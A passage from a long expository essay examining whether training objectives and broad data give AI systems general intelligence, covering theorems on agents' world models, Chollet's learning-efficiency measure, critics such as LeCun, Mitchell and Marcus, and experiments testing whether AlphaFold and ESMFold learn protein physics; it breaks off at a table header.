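A system that succeeds at enough different tasks may have to learn how its environment works. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove a version of this for agents, systems that choose actions in pursuit of goals. Their theorem assumes that the environment has a finite number of states, and that the agent can observe all of them and get from any one to any other. It also assumes that the agent has at least two actions, that the probabilities of their effects never change, and that the agent always makes the same choice in the same circumstances.

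A goal in the theorem is a sequence of subgoals, such as reaching a workshop and then picking up a tool, or a choice between several such sequences. Its depth n is the number of subgoals in the longest sequence. For every goal up to that depth, the agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. Someone who can give the agent goals and watch what it does can then work out P, the probability that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state, with an error of at most

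√[ 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ]

If P is 1/2, the failure rate δ is 0.1 and the depth n is 201, the error is at most about 0.05. Greater depth or a lower failure rate makes the reconstruction more accurate. An agent that meets the conditions must therefore contain a predictive model of its environment, however its developers trained it.

The proof uses the agent's choices to infer a probability. Suppose a robot's push opens a sticky door 70% of the time. The robot must make 100 pushes and aim for the door to open either at most k times or more than k times. Its first action commits it to one of these goals. A competent robot will choose "more than 50" if k is 50 and "at most 90" if k is 90. Its choice changes near k = 70, which reveals the probability.

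This method fails if the agent has only immediate goals. A robot that wants the door open after its next action needs to know only that pushing works better than pulling. It would push whether the success rates were 70% and 30% or 99% and 1%, so its choice does not reveal them. Richens and colleagues prove this in general by constructing an agent that is optimal for every next-step goal whatever the probabilities are. An agent trained on one short-range goal might still learn a model of its environment, but the theorem does not imply that it must.

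The proof requires a set of goals, and winning at chess is only one, though it is long-range. Even for an agent that could reach any chess position on request, the theorem would show only that it contains a model of chess. The theorem does not directly cover pretraining either, because a model that predicts a fixed text does not act on an environment. It is more relevant to language models that work as agents, and there it favours the breadth view because its result depends on the range of goals rather than the form of the training objective.

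The real world does not meet the theorem's conditions, but some of them can be relaxed. In an experiment with 20 states and 5 actions, Richens and colleagues recovered fairly accurate models from agents that failed completely at some goals. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the proof to agents that see only part of their environment or choose at random, and requires success on fewer goals. The original theorem shows that an agent's behaviour contains information about its environment, but not that the agent uses this information to plan.

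### New problems and missing practice

Breadth of data easily explains why a model can do what many people have written about, but it explains success on new problems less easily. In 2026, as the programmer Simon Willison noted on his weblog, an unreleased OpenAI model resolved the Navier–Stokes existence and smoothness problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. No training text could have contained the resolution, because nobody had found it.

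Defenders can reply that the text contained the techniques and that the model combined them. This is plausible, but the range of subjects in the data doesn't explain how the model learned to choose and combine techniques. *Scaling is Subtler than it Seems* concedes that web text rarely contains new mathematics, so a model that gets better at predicting the web would get better at new mathematics only very slowly. Its solution is still more data, which AI companies get by paying people to perform rare tasks and record their reasoning, or by generating artificial examples. Making useful material more common in the training data also helps explain why small recent models outperform huge older ones.

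McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *Embers of autoregression*, object more directly to the claim that the objective contributes little. They argue that next-word prediction over internet text pushes models towards particular strategies, and that knowing this helps predict where the models will fail. For instance, a system trained to favour probable text may get an easy task wrong because the right answer is an improbable string of words, an error that would be hard to predict from a list of the topics in the data.

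Text about a skill also differs from practice of it. A published program seldom includes its author's failed attempts, and the record of a negotiation doesn't show what the other side would have accepted. Andrew Ho, a former OpenAI researcher, similarly argues in The Decoder's *Ex-OpenAI researcher bets $100 billion will flow into training data* that even a record of someone doing a job well leaves it unclear whether other approaches would have worked. Ho thinks most economically important skills barely appear in existing datasets, though he has a commercial interest in saying so because he now sells such data.

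In *Large Language Models Are General — But Not That General*, a letter in The Batch (2025), the computer scientist Andrew Ng accepts that the public web made language models general, but only to a degree. After training on nearly all the open web, he wrote, models still had trouble using simple websites reliably. To improve them, developers built simulated environments where a model could repeatedly practise a narrow set of tasks. People learn a wider range of tasks from far less text and practice, so breadth of data cannot be the only route to generality.

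Whether such practice counts against the breadth view depends on how data is defined. Freethink's history would treat the model's own scored attempts as one more source of data. But the reward influences which attempts the model makes, so this data is not independent of the objective.

### Secondhand knowledge

People usually write about the world after they have made some sense of it. Tycho Brahe spent more than twenty years recording the positions of the planets, and Johannes Kepler later used those records to find a rule relating a planet's distance from the Sun to the time it takes to complete an orbit. A model trained on textbooks is given that rule and the reasons for it in words, while one trained only on Brahe's tables would have to repeat Kepler's work. Casual text has the same advantage to a lesser degree. When people argue online about which cheese belongs in a salad, words such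 as "crumbly" convey knowledge that somebody gained by handling cheese.

AlphaFold had no such explanations to learn from. It trained mainly on protein structures that laboratories had measured over some fifty years, a collection that now holds about 200,000. Its designers compensated for the shortage of data by building in what biologists already knew. For example, the system compares a protein with its evolutionary relatives, because parts that touch in the folded protein tend to change together over time. AlphaFold may have few equals partly because measurements at the frontier of a science are often scarce and nobody has yet explained them in writing.

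If this is right, language models owe part of their generality to the people whose observations and reasoning the text records, and their advantage should shrink where human understanding ends. Mathematics is a partial exception, because a model can check a proof without new measurements. Text also leaves out much of what people observe. Researchers at Meta and New York University call it a lossy compression of reality, according to The Decoder. Applying next-token prediction to sequences that no person composed, such as DNA, directly tests how much the human explanations matter.

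## The case that narrow training produces skill and not intelligence

If much of language models' range comes from what people have already written, a critic can accept all their abilities and still deny that they are intelligent. A student who memorises 10,000 exam answers will pass many exams, and one who memorises 100,000 will pass more, but an examiner cannot tell from these passes how either student would handle a question that nobody had prepared an answer for. On this view, performing well on many tasks is poor evidence of intelligence unless we account for what the training data supplied.

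### Intelligence as efficient learning

François Chollet, then an AI researcher at Google, gave this view its most exact form in *On the Measure of Intelligence*. His measure of how efficiently a system learns is, in schematic form,

intelligence = average over tasks of [ skill × generalization difficulty / (priors + experience) ]

Skill is the system's level of performance on a task. Priors are whatever the system has at the start that helps with the task, and experience is the relevant information it receives afterwards. Generalization difficulty is the share of the solution that the training examples do not reveal. If the shortest program that handles the training examples also handles the test, the difficulty is zero, and skill on that task adds nothing to the system's intelligence score. The full formula also weights tasks by importance and averages over different courses of training.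 Chollet measures priors, experience and difficulty by the lengths of shortest programs, so no algorithm can compute the score exactly, which is also true of Legg and Hutter's measure.

Experience in this sense differs from the amount of data. Once the system has fully learned from a game, a second copy adds no experience because it contains no new information for that system. Information that the system failed to learn counts again each time it appears, so slow learners accumulate more experience.

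Suppose that a person and an engine reach the same chess rating, the person after 1,000 games and the engine after 40 million. To keep the sums simple, count experience in games and assume that each game brings the same amount of new information. If skill and generalization difficulty are equal, they cancel, which leaves

person's score / engine's score = (engine's priors + 40,000,000) / (person's priors + 1,000)

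If neither learner knew anything useful beforehand, the person scores 40,000 times higher, even though the two have the same rating. But the person did know something. If that knowledge was worth 199,000 games and the engine had none, the ratio falls to 200. If it was worth 39,999,000 games, the two learners tie. The result therefore depends heavily on how many games the person's prior knowledge was worth, which nobody has measured.

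Defenders of today's systems argue that pretraining does for a language model what evolution and childhood do for a person, so a fair comparison would count both as part of the person's training. Evolution gives people a great deal before their first lesson, including a readiness to see the world as made of objects and to treat other creatures as having goals. An adult beginner at chess has also played other games and can read a book in which a master explains the openings.

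There is a limit to how much prior information the reply can attribute to evolution. The human genome has about 3 billion letters of 2 bits each, so it can carry at most about 750 megabytes, while Olmo 3's pretraining text comes to roughly 20 terabytes. Evolution took an immense amount of trial and error to find those 750 megabytes, but Chollet's formula counts only the information a learner starts with against it and ignores the search that produced it. The comparison of sizes still doesn't settle how large human priors are for any given task, because a small amount of well-chosen information can be more useful than a much larger amount.

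Another reply is that language models can learn in context, from a few examples in the prompt. Not counting pretraining as experience raises a model's score less than it might seem, because the knowledge it gained there then mostly counts as priors, which are also in the denominator. But only knowledge relevant to the task counts. If a model learns a newly invented card game from three sample hands, and nothing in its training text resembles the game, its priors and experience are both small and its score should be high. The same performance should score low if the web contains a hundred guides to the game, because the model's priors are then large.

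Chollet designed a set of visual puzzles, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), to test this kind of learning while relying as little as possible on prior knowledge. ARC Prize, the organisation that runs the tests, defines AGI as a system that can match the learning efficiency of humans. So on this view machines, including language models, could in principle be intelligent.

*On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a commentary written as a dialogue, accepts that efficient learning is one manifestation of intelligence but doubts that it is all people ordinarily mean by the word. This doubt seems justified, because an elderly mathematician may learn new subjects slowly and still find a proof that everyone else has missed. Even if she needed fifty years of practice to find it, few people would call her unintelligent.

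### What text leaves out

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, agrees with Sutskever that prediction is a good way to learn about the world, but he objects to choosing text as the thing to predict. In *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), a conversation with a Google executive, he explains that text is unusually easy to predict because a vocabulary is finite, so a model can give a probability to every word that might come next. Nobody can do this for every possible next frame of a video. Even a picture of 100 by 100 black or white dots has 2^10,000 possible versions, and earlier frames do not determine details such as how each leaf on a tree moves.

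LeCun's remedy is to have the network predict a simplified description of the next frame and ignore the details, much as the ideal gas law predicts the pressure of a gas without tracking any molecule. In his design, the joint-embedding predictive architecture, a network learns to describe its input and to predict how that description will change. The main difficulty is that a network could make perfect predictions and learn nothing by describing every input identically, so the training method has to prevent this.

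LeCun wants AI systems to acquire a world model, which predicts how an imagined action would change the current state of the world. An agent with a world model can test a plan before acting, even in a situation it has never met. Babies seem to build one by experiment. LeCun describes eight-month-olds in high chairs throwing one toy after another to the floor, and by about ten months they are fascinated by a helium balloon because it doesn't fall. Adults rarely write such facts down because every reader knows them. In a remark from the GPT-4 period, quoted in Language Log's *LLM vs. a cat?*, he claimed that a cat understands the physical world and plans much better than the largest language models.

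His best-known argument compares quantities of data. Economist Writing Every Day's *Meta AI Chief Yann LeCun Notes Limits of Large Language Models* quotes his figures: a four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and the optic nerve carries about a megabyte per second. This gives

16,000 hours × 3,600 seconds × 1,000,000 bytes ≈ 6 × 10^13 bytes

which LeCun rounds to 10^14. That is about as much as the training text of a large language model, which a person would need 400,000 years to read. The Next Web's *A four-year-old has seen more of the world than ChatGPT* acknowledges that what a child sees is highly repetitive, but adds that it is dense with information about how the world works.

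Counting only words gives a very different result. *AI Learning Efficiency*, an essay by a parent of two young children, assumes that a child hears 100 words a minute for 12 hours a day. Even at that deliberately high rate, a child hears only about 105 million words by the age of four. Olmo 3's pretraining used roughly 50,000 times as many tokens. By this count children learn language from very little data, but if sight counts too, a child has received as much raw data as the model, and the child's apparent advantage in efficiency shrinks or disappears. A critic who holds both that models lack the child's data and that models need far more data than a child does has to say which data count.

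People who are blind from birth are a more direct problem for the argument from quantity, because they receive almost none of LeCun's 10^14 bytes yet reason as well as anyone else except where sight is directly relevant. A comment on *dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap*, a LessWrong essay, makes this point about blind and deafblind people, and adds that leading models also train on images, which a count of text omits. But blind children still touch, move and drop things, so the objection weakens LeCun's case for learning by seeing more than his case for learning by acting.

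Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks of the University of California San Diego reject even that requirement. In an essay for *Nature*, which Erika Johnson summarises for the university, they argue that current language models already have general intelligence. They point out that the physicist Stephen Hawking communicated almost entirely through text and synthesised speech without becoming less intelligent. But Hawking grew up with full use of his body, so his case shows only that intelligence can continue without movement, not that it can develop without it.

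### Whether people are general

LeCun has also attacked the standard by which people call machines narrow. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder et al., 2026), which he co-wrote, denies that human intelligence is general in any meaningful way. It argues that evolution shaped people for a limited set of tasks that mattered for survival, and that they do not notice how poor they are at everything else. Magnus Carlsen, for example, is widely regarded as the greatest chess player in history, yet he loses to ordinary software that is not especially hard to write. The paper concludes that humans are bad at chess and that Carlsen is good only by human standards.

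Goldfeder and colleagues would replace AGI with what they call superhuman adaptable intelligence, meaning a system that can learn to outperform people at any task people can do, and can also learn useful tasks that people can't do. They would measure it by how quickly it learns new skills. This is close to Chollet's proposal, but they object to his use of the word "general" and to his preference for comparing machines with people.

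Goldfeder and colleagues see AlphaFold's narrowness as a strength. They argue that a system with limited resources will usually do better at one task if it does not have to use them on others, and that training on unrelated tasks can make a network worse at each. They therefore doubt that a system trained both to predict protein structures and to fold laundry would match a protein specialist, unless it developed specialised parts of its own. They take it as support for specialisation that some large models already send each input to a different subset of their weights. But this also shows how a single broad system might contain many specialists, so building them separately could have little advantage.

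Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and Elon Musk replied that the argument rests on a confusion between general and universal intelligence. They consider the brain general because it could learn anything a computer can compute, given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that real brains have little time, memory or data and can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems.

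That answer is true, but it proves less than Goldfeder and colleagues want. The no-free-lunch theorem they rely on averages over all possible problems, most of which are random noise. People could be hopeless at those and still be general over the problems that anyone has a reason to solve. The chess example compares finished performance, but Goldfeder and colleagues recommend measuring speed of learning. By that measure, a person who plays a decent game after a few hundred attempts compares well with an engine that needed millions. Their argument is most useful as a warning that "as general as a human" describes a particular profile of abilities, and that a machine could be just as adaptable with a different one.

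### Right answers for the wrong reasons

Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, is more concerned with how a system reaches a correct answer. In *Jagged Intelligence* (The Yale Review, 2026), she describes a network that classified photographs of skin lesions very accurately. It was more likely to call a lesion malignant if the photograph contained a ruler, because rulers appeared more often beside malignant lesions than benign ones in the training images. This shortcut would fail in a clinic that never used rulers.

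Her example for language models comes from researchers at Apple, who added irrelevant remarks to school arithmetic problems. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's are smaller than average. The answer is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190, because the smaller kiwis still count. A solver that had learned to subtract the number after "but" would get 185. In 2025 the researchers reported that every model they tested did substantially worse on problems with such remarks.

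Mitchell argues that tests designed for people rely on unstated assumptions. An examiner can infer that a candidate who does well will cope with similar problems, because human skills tend to go together and no candidate has memorised much of the internet. These assumptions are unsafe for a language model, which has uneven abilities and may have memorised the answers. GPT-4, for instance, did exceptionally well on programming problems published before its training data ended in 2021 and much worse on later ones. Mitchell attributes the difference between people and language models to how they learn: people seek out information, intervene in the world and care about the results, whereas a language model in training passively predicts the next token.

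Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist at New York University, has made a more mechanical version of the argument since the 1990s. In *This one important fact about current AI explains almost everything*, he argues that unusual cases often require a system to generalise beyond the space of its training examples, and that the way neural networks learn makes this inherently difficult. In one of his early examples, a network learns to copy four-digit binary numbers, but every training example is even, so the last digit is always 0. When shown 1111, a person who has grasped the rule answers 1111, but a simple network tends to answer 1110. This is because training adjusts the weights for each output digit separately, and 0 was the correct last digit in every training example.

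A network that applies the same weights at every position can avoid this mistake, because whatever it learns about the first digit also applies to the last. Language models reuse their weights across positions in a text, so the example doesn't apply to them directly. But the designers built in the assumption that position doesn't matter, which Chollet would count as a prior. The same problem remains wherever designers haven't built in the right assumption and the network can't infer it from the data.

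In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus extend the point from errors to successes. In a 1964 experiment, pigeons learned to pick out photographs with people in them, including ones they had never seen. Few psychologists would infer that the pigeons could reason flexibly about people. In a more recent comparison, language models often gave news sources the same reliability ratings as human judges but used different criteria. When the evidence was thin, the people tended to lower their confidence or withhold judgement, while the models gave confident ratings.

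Such cases show that systems can reach right answers by poor methods, but not that they usually do. A model's wrong answer to the kiwi problem is weak evidence of how it solved the problems it got right. People make systematic errors too, and Chen and his co-authors note that no one denies human intelligence because of false memories and cognitive biases. Mitchell would answer that human errors are at least familiar, so other people can anticipate them.

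New mathematics is the hardest evidence for this position to explain, because no model can have memorised it. In November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge used Anthropic's models to prove the generalised Riemann hypothesis, a stronger form of the most famous open problem in mathematics. In *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, Marcus (2026) calls the result "truly, genuinely amazing" but denies that it shows general intelligence, since an exceptional mathematician guided the work for months. A month earlier, in *Brief remark on OpenAI’s giant math drop* (2026), Marcus had allowed that OpenAI's new mathematical results might be a step towards AGI, but said they might equally reflect a clever use of automatic proof checking, with no generality outside mathematics. This is a stronger objection than the one about human guidance, which will matter less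 as models need less of it. Skill in a field where a program can check every step might never carry over to fields without such checks.

### Achievement without efficient learning

Scott Aaronson, a theoretical computer scientist, makes the opposite point in the title of *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), where he uses "stochastic parrots" ironically. Critics coined the phrase in 2021 for systems that recombine language without understanding it. The proof of the hypothesis is 17.4 million lines long and written in Lean, a proof-checking language. It is correct whether or not the models that helped produce it learned efficiently.

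Chen and his co-authors deny that speed or efficiency defines intelligence. Efficiency also deserves less weight in machines than in people, because a person's training benefits one person, whereas a developer can train a model once, at enormous expense, and then run thousands of copies. Inefficient learning matters most where there is little to learn from, as with a new disease or an unfamiliar machine. In those cases, Chollet's measure gives information that a list of achievements does not.

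Inefficient learning does not make a system safe either. Danks observes that people are building systems that can affect the world without a human in between. *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (Brown University, 2026) reports that LeCun called language systems "completely helpless" in the physical world and warned that it might be dangerous for a system to act when it cannot predict the outcome. If he is right, a lack of intelligence in his sense adds to the danger. Mitchell accepts that today's systems can assist or even replace human intelligence in some domains, and she wants to understand their abilities partly to know how much supervision they need.

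### What each position predicts

Defenders of the three positions rarely state them as predictions, and some would accept only weaker versions of the predictions in the table. The positions also overlap. Uneven abilities, for example, fit both the breadth view and the view that training gives only skill, so unevenness alone is not evidence for one over the other. If a network learned the rules behind a narrow set of data and could apply them to unfamiliar inputs, that would be evidence against the claim that training yields only shortcuts, but it would not show that the network could do anything else.

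| Question | A hard enough objective suffices | Generality comes from broad data | Training gives skill without intelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do networks learn the structure behind their data? | Yes, increasingly so as they get better at meeting the objective | Yes, where varied data make memorising inefficient, but only for the domains covered | Only in part; they rely on shortcuts that fail on unfamiliar inputs |
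| Does training in one domain help in another? | Yes, if the first domain is demanding enough to require general methods | Mainly where the domains share concepts or methods | Little beyond closely similar tasks; each new domain needs its own data or built-in knowledge |
| Do abilities rise together? | Broadly yes, as the loss falls or the reward rises | Only as far as the data cover them; each ability depends on its share of the examples | No; success at one task is a poor guide to success at similar ones |
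| Do failures persist where text says little? | They shrink as prediction improves, because text indirectly reflects the world | They persist until developers add suitable data, and then shrink | They persist, and more text will not remove them; LeCun expects progress to require a different kind of training |

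## Do protein-structure predictors learn physics?

AlphaFold has a narrow objective and narrow data, so it offers a test of whether such training can teach a network the rules behind its examples. Here the rules come from physics. A protein is a chain of amino acids, which biochemists call residues once they are linked, and the chain folds into a shape that largely determines what the protein does. Anfinsen's dogma, a principle from the 1960s, holds that the chain settles into the shape with the lowest free energy. If E(s, x) is the free energy of a sequence s in a shape x, then

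folded structure = the shape x that makes E(s, x) smallest

Predicting the structure this way requires a formula for E that is accurate and quick to compute, and a search through the possible shapes. If each residue in a chain of 100 could take only three positions, there would be 3^100 shapes, or about 5 × 10^47.

A network could learn to approximate the energy function E and to search it. It could also learn to recognise which known fold a sequence resembles, without learning what holds that fold together. Both methods give right answers for most natural proteins, so telling them apart requires testing the network on unusual inputs.

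### From sequence to coordinates

Jumper, Evans and colleagues (2021) describe AlphaFold 2 in *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold*. The system first searches databases of more than two billion protein sequences for evolutionary relatives of the target protein. It lines these up in a table called a multiple sequence alignment, with one row for each protein and one column for each position in the chain. When two residues touch in the folded protein, their columns tend to change together. The system can also use the known structures of a few relatives as templates.

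A second table, the pair representation, holds a list of numbers for every pair of residues, which come to encode how the two are placed relative to each other. The Evoformer, a stack of 48 processing blocks, passes information back and forth between the tables. It also updates the pairs in groups of three, because distances in space have to be consistent. If residue A is 3 ångströms from B and B is 4 from C, then A and C can be at most 7 apart. (An ångström, Å, is a ten-billionth of a metre.)

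The last part of the network turns the pair representation into coordinates. It treats each residue as a rigid body with a position and an orientation, starts all the residues at the same point, and moves and rotates them into place. AlphaFold then feeds the result back through the whole network several times. It also outputs two estimates of the structure's accuracy, pLDDT for each residue and pTM for the whole protein.

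The main loss is the frame-aligned point error (FAPE). To compute it, the training program lays the predicted structure over the measured one so that one residue matches exactly in position and orientation. It measures how far each atom then lies from its true place, repeats this for every residue, and averages:

FAPE = average over residues k and atoms i of min( c, | R_k⁻¹(x_i − t_k) − R*_k⁻¹(x*_i − t*_k) | )

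Here x_i is the predicted position of atom i, t_k and R_k are the predicted position and orientation of residue k, and the starred symbols are the measured values. The cap c limits the penalty for any one atom. Suppose a protein has two equal halves, each predicted perfectly but badly placed relative to the other. Relative to either half, only the atoms in the other half are misplaced, so the loss is at most c/2. FAPE also penalises mirror images, which a loss based only on distances between atoms would not.

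AlphaFold 2's main training loss contains no forces or energies. The smaller losses include one for filling in hidden entries in the sequence alignment and one, added late in training, that penalizes impossible bond geometry. A conventional physics program tidies the finished structure but doesn't make it measurably more accurate. Jumper and colleagues note that AlphaFold forms hydrogen bonds correctly without being given a scoring function for them. Most of whatever physics it has must therefore have come from its training examples. These were measured structures released by April 2018 and an earlier version's confident predictions for some of about 350,000 other sequences.

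### AlphaFold 3 and protein language models

AlphaFold 3 (2024) predicts how proteins fit together with DNA, RNA and small molecules. Masters, Mahmoud and Lill (2025), in *Investigating whether deep learning models for co-folding learn the physics*, describe the main changes. A diffusion model now produces the coordinates, starting from random atom positions. Dropping the residue frames that FAPE relies on let the developers train the model on nearly all available structural data. Evolutionary data also has a smaller role, though the alignment is still an input.

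Protein language models do not use the alignment. In training, the network learns to predict hidden residues in a sequence from the rest. Because the training set contains many related proteins, the network can learn which residues change together and store this in its weights. ESMFold, the best-known structure predictor of this kind, works from a single sequence. In *Adversarial Sequence Mutations in AlphaFold and ESMFold Reveal Nonphysical Structural Invariance*, Feldman, Brogi and Skolnick (2026) note that ESMFold is substantially less accurate than AlphaFold 3 on standard tests.

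Its successor, ESMFold2, seems to have closed that gap. Callaway and Naddaf (2026), in *New protein-folding AI vastly expands on Alphafold's efforts*, report that ESMFold2 has produced an open atlas that greatly enlarges the known protein universe. Tamarind Bio's *The Open Models that Outperform AlphaFold3* reports that ESMFold2 and two other open models outperformed AlphaFold 3 in the company's own tests. These comparisons do not show whether enlarging the language model caused the improvement, because the systems also differ in many other ways.

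### Blind tests

The Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction (CASP) has tested prediction methods every two years since 1994. Laboratories supply the sequences of proteins whose structures they have not yet published, research groups submit predictions, and independent assessors compare the predictions with the measured structures. At CASP14, in 2020, AlphaFold 2's median backbone error was 0.96 Å, less than the width of a carbon atom (about 1.4 Å), while the next best method's was 2.8 Å.

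By 2024, predictors had little room left to improve on single proteins. According to *CASP16 protein monomer structure prediction assessment*, at least one participating group found the right overall fold for each target. In *Progress and Bottlenecks for Deep Learning in Computational Structure Biology*, Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues (2025) think that most predictions now agree with experiment about as closely as experimental error allows. They describe AlphaFold 3 as a modest improvement on AlphaFold 2.

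Antibodies bound to their targets are still difficult to predict, probably because the two share no evolutionary record of where they touch. For RNA, deep learning did no better than traditional methods, and both did very badly when no similar structure was known. Kryshtafovych and colleagues attribute this mainly to the small number of known RNA structures. But RNA obeys the same physical laws as proteins, so a network that had learned those laws from proteins should have needed fewer RNA examples. This inference is uncertain, because RNA holds itself together in different ways, and a network could have learned a good deal that is true only of proteins.

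CASP's *17th Community Wide Experiment on the Critical Assessment of Techniques* (2026) describes a "performance plateau" and says the 2026 round concentrates on weak areas. Results came out at the end of November. Mao and Yang's report for the Chinese news agency Xinhua, *我国科研团队夺得蛋白质结构预测国际赛事多项第一* (2026), says a team from Nankai University and the National Supercomputer Center in Tianjin came first in several categories, including single proteins and immune complexes. The team's system, EnsembleFold, gathers more evolutionary data, runs several existing kinds of predictor in parallel and selects the best candidate. The rankings don't show how much accuracy improved, but these methods would help whether or not the underlying networks have learned any physics.

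### Evidence for a learned energy function

Roney and Ovchinnikov (2022), in *State-of-the-Art Estimation of Protein Model Accuracy Using AlphaFold*, propose that AlphaFold 2 uses an alignment of related sequences to find roughly the right shape, then refines it with a learned approximation to an energy function. By "energy" they mean a score, not in physical units, that is best near the true structure and tracks how likely the sequence is to adopt a given shape.

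To test this, they took 133 proteins, each with thousands of decoys, which are candidate structures of varying quality. They gave AlphaFold a protein's sequence and one decoy as a template, but no alignment. They also removed the decoy's own sequence and most of its side-chain atoms, so that AlphaFold could not simply match one sequence to the other. The score for each decoy was

score = pLDDT × pTM × similarity between the decoy and AlphaFold's output

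The last factor is needed because AlphaFold's confidence applies to its own output, which may no longer match the decoy. Similarity here is the TM-score, which compares the overall shapes of two structures on a scale from 0 to 1. Structures that score above 0.5 usually have the same fold.

Roney and Ovchinnikov then compared the order of the scores with the true order of quality, using a rank correlation that equals 1 when the orders are identical. The correlation averaged 0.925 for AlphaFold, 0.831 for DeepAccNet (a network built to judge structures) and 0.760 for the Rosetta software's hand-designed energy function. AlphaFold also beat every method entered in the corresponding contest at CASP14, where the proteins were new to it. Yet it could recognise good structures that it was unable to find itself. When it had neither alignment nor template, its own predictions for the 133 proteins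 had an average TM-score of only 0.408.

If poor search limits AlphaFold's accuracy, searching more widely should improve it. Roney and Ovchinnikov linked two copies of AlphaFold so that one proposed structures and the other scored them, and adjusted the proposals to raise the second copy's confidence. This improved the TM-score by more than 0.1 for 50 of 123 proteins, although some searches got stuck on poor structures.

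AlphaFold had no related sequences to look up, so these results are hard to explain as lookup alone. It must have learned something about which sequences suit which shapes. But the decoys at CASP14 were the best 150 predictions from automatic servers, so they were fairly realistic structures for natural proteins. Ranking them well does not show how the score behaves for combinations of sequence and structure that nature would never produce.

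Mehta (2026), in *Neural spectroscopy of AlphaFold2 reveals encoded protein conformational landscapes*, looked for physical knowledge by damaging the network. Mehta, an independent researcher, replaced the weights W in the first d blocks of the Evoformer with

W′ = λ · G(W)

where G slightly blurs each weight with its neighbours and λ, usually 0.75, shrinks them all. For ubiquitin, a small and thoroughly studied protein, the prediction stayed within 0.85 Å of the true structure with 4 to 20 blocks altered. It came apart as the number rose further, reaching an error of 23 Å at 34 blocks. The contacts within the protein broke in the order that chemists have established by unfolding it in the laboratory. Random changes of the same size produced broken chains instead, so the orderly unfolding depended on the pattern in the weights.

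The match is striking because nobody trained AlphaFold to predict how proteins unfold, but it covers only one protein, ubiquitin. Mehta also had to limit the alignment to 64 sequences, because using more suppressed the effect. Altering the first three blocks of the network made the structure collapse, but altering the first two or four did not, which looks like a quirk of the network rather than a property of ubiquitin. For α-synuclein, a protein with no fixed structure, five separately trained versions of AlphaFold gave five different results.

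### Ruined binding sites

A system that understood binding should notice when a binding site no longer works. Masters and colleagues tested AlphaFold 3 on 285 known complexes of a protein and a ligand, a small molecule that attaches to it. They counted a predicted ligand position as correct if its atoms were, on a root-mean-square average, within 2 Å of the measured ones. They then changed every residue whose side chain touched the ligand, in three ways:

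- **Removal:** they replaced each residue with glycine, the smallest amino acid, which takes away nearly all the side-chain contacts.
- **Packing:** they replaced each with phenylalanine, which is bulky and water-repelling and fills up the pocket.
- **Inversion:** they replaced each with an amino acid of very different size and polarity.

Of the ligands that AlphaFold 3 had placed correctly in the intact sites, more than half stayed in the same position after each kind of change. High confidence did little to rule out this error. Among complexes with confidence above 80, AlphaFold 3 had placed 78% of ligands correctly in the intact sites, and it still put 42% to 52% in the original position after the changes.

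Masters and colleagues simulated the physics for one example, the protein CDK2 with its ligand ATP, but did not make the altered proteins in a laboratory. The simulated ATP was bound 61% of the time in the intact site, 42% after removal, and never after packing or inversion. Predicting that the ligand stays in place after removal is therefore defensible, because the protein's backbone still holds it to some extent. The packing and inversion results are much stronger evidence against the idea that the predictors learn physics. Some predictions for these two cases had overlapping atoms, which even a crude energy function would forbid.

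AlphaFold 3 did respond partly to some changes. As Masters and colleagues blocked more of the sites where glucose forms hydrogen bonds, AlphaFold 3 gradually moved the glucose out of its pocket, though it kept it nearby. When they gave an ATP-like ligand more and more positive charge, AlphaFold 3 eventually moved part of it out of a positively charged pocket. They suggest that AlphaFold 3 is insensitive to mutation because changing about a dozen residues probably leaves the database search with the same relatives and templates, so most of the network's input is unchanged.

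### Scrambled sequences

Feldman, Brogi and Skolnick made much larger changes, replacing 5%, 10%, 20%, 40% and 70% of the residues in 200 proteins published after AlphaFold 3's training cutoff. They chose substitutions that should do the most harm, such as a large polar residue in place of a small water-repelling one, and concentrated them near the middle of the chain. They then measured the TM-score between the predictions for the altered and original sequences.

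On average, AlphaFold 3 still predicted the same fold for single-chain proteins after 40% of their residues were replaced. Whether it had trained on similar sequences made no clear difference. Its average confidence fell slowly and was still 0.62 at 20% mutation, just above the usual threshold for a confident prediction. The predicted surfaces where chains meet were more sensitive, and about half had changed by 20% mutation.

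Related natural proteins often share a fold even when most of their residues differ, so a predictor should tolerate some substitutions. But natural selection has removed the substitutions that ruin a protein, and Feldman and colleagues deliberately picked harmful ones. Nobody has measured the structures of these mutants. A few may fold normally, though it is implausible that most do at the higher mutation levels.

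The training objective helps explain this behaviour. According to Jumper and colleagues, AlphaFold learns to predict the structure most likely to appear in the Protein Data Bank, the public archive of measured structures. Almost everything in that archive is a stable natural protein, so training would not have penalised a network for predicting a well-folded structure from a sequence too disrupted to fold.

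ESMFold's predictions changed more than AlphaFold's. With 40% of one protein mutated, the TM-score between the new and original predictions was 0.29 for ESMFold and 0.75 for AlphaFold 3. ESMFold's new structure may still be wrong, but the difference suggests that some of AlphaFold's insensitivity comes from its inputs and training rather than from something all such networks share.

### What the alignment supplies

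Feldman and Skolnick (2026), in *AlphaInterp*, examined how AlphaFold 3 depends on alignments. Its predictions for 400 proteins had a mean TM-score against the measured structures of 0.94 with alignments and 0.54 without them. They conclude that AlphaFold 3 works much like an advanced fold-recognition system.

The drop alone doesn't establish this, because Roney and Ovchinnikov's account predicts it too. If the alignment guides the search, then taking it away should ruin the predictions however good the learned energy function is. The experiments that vary the alignment are more revealing:

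| Alignment given to AlphaFold 3 | Result |
|---|---|
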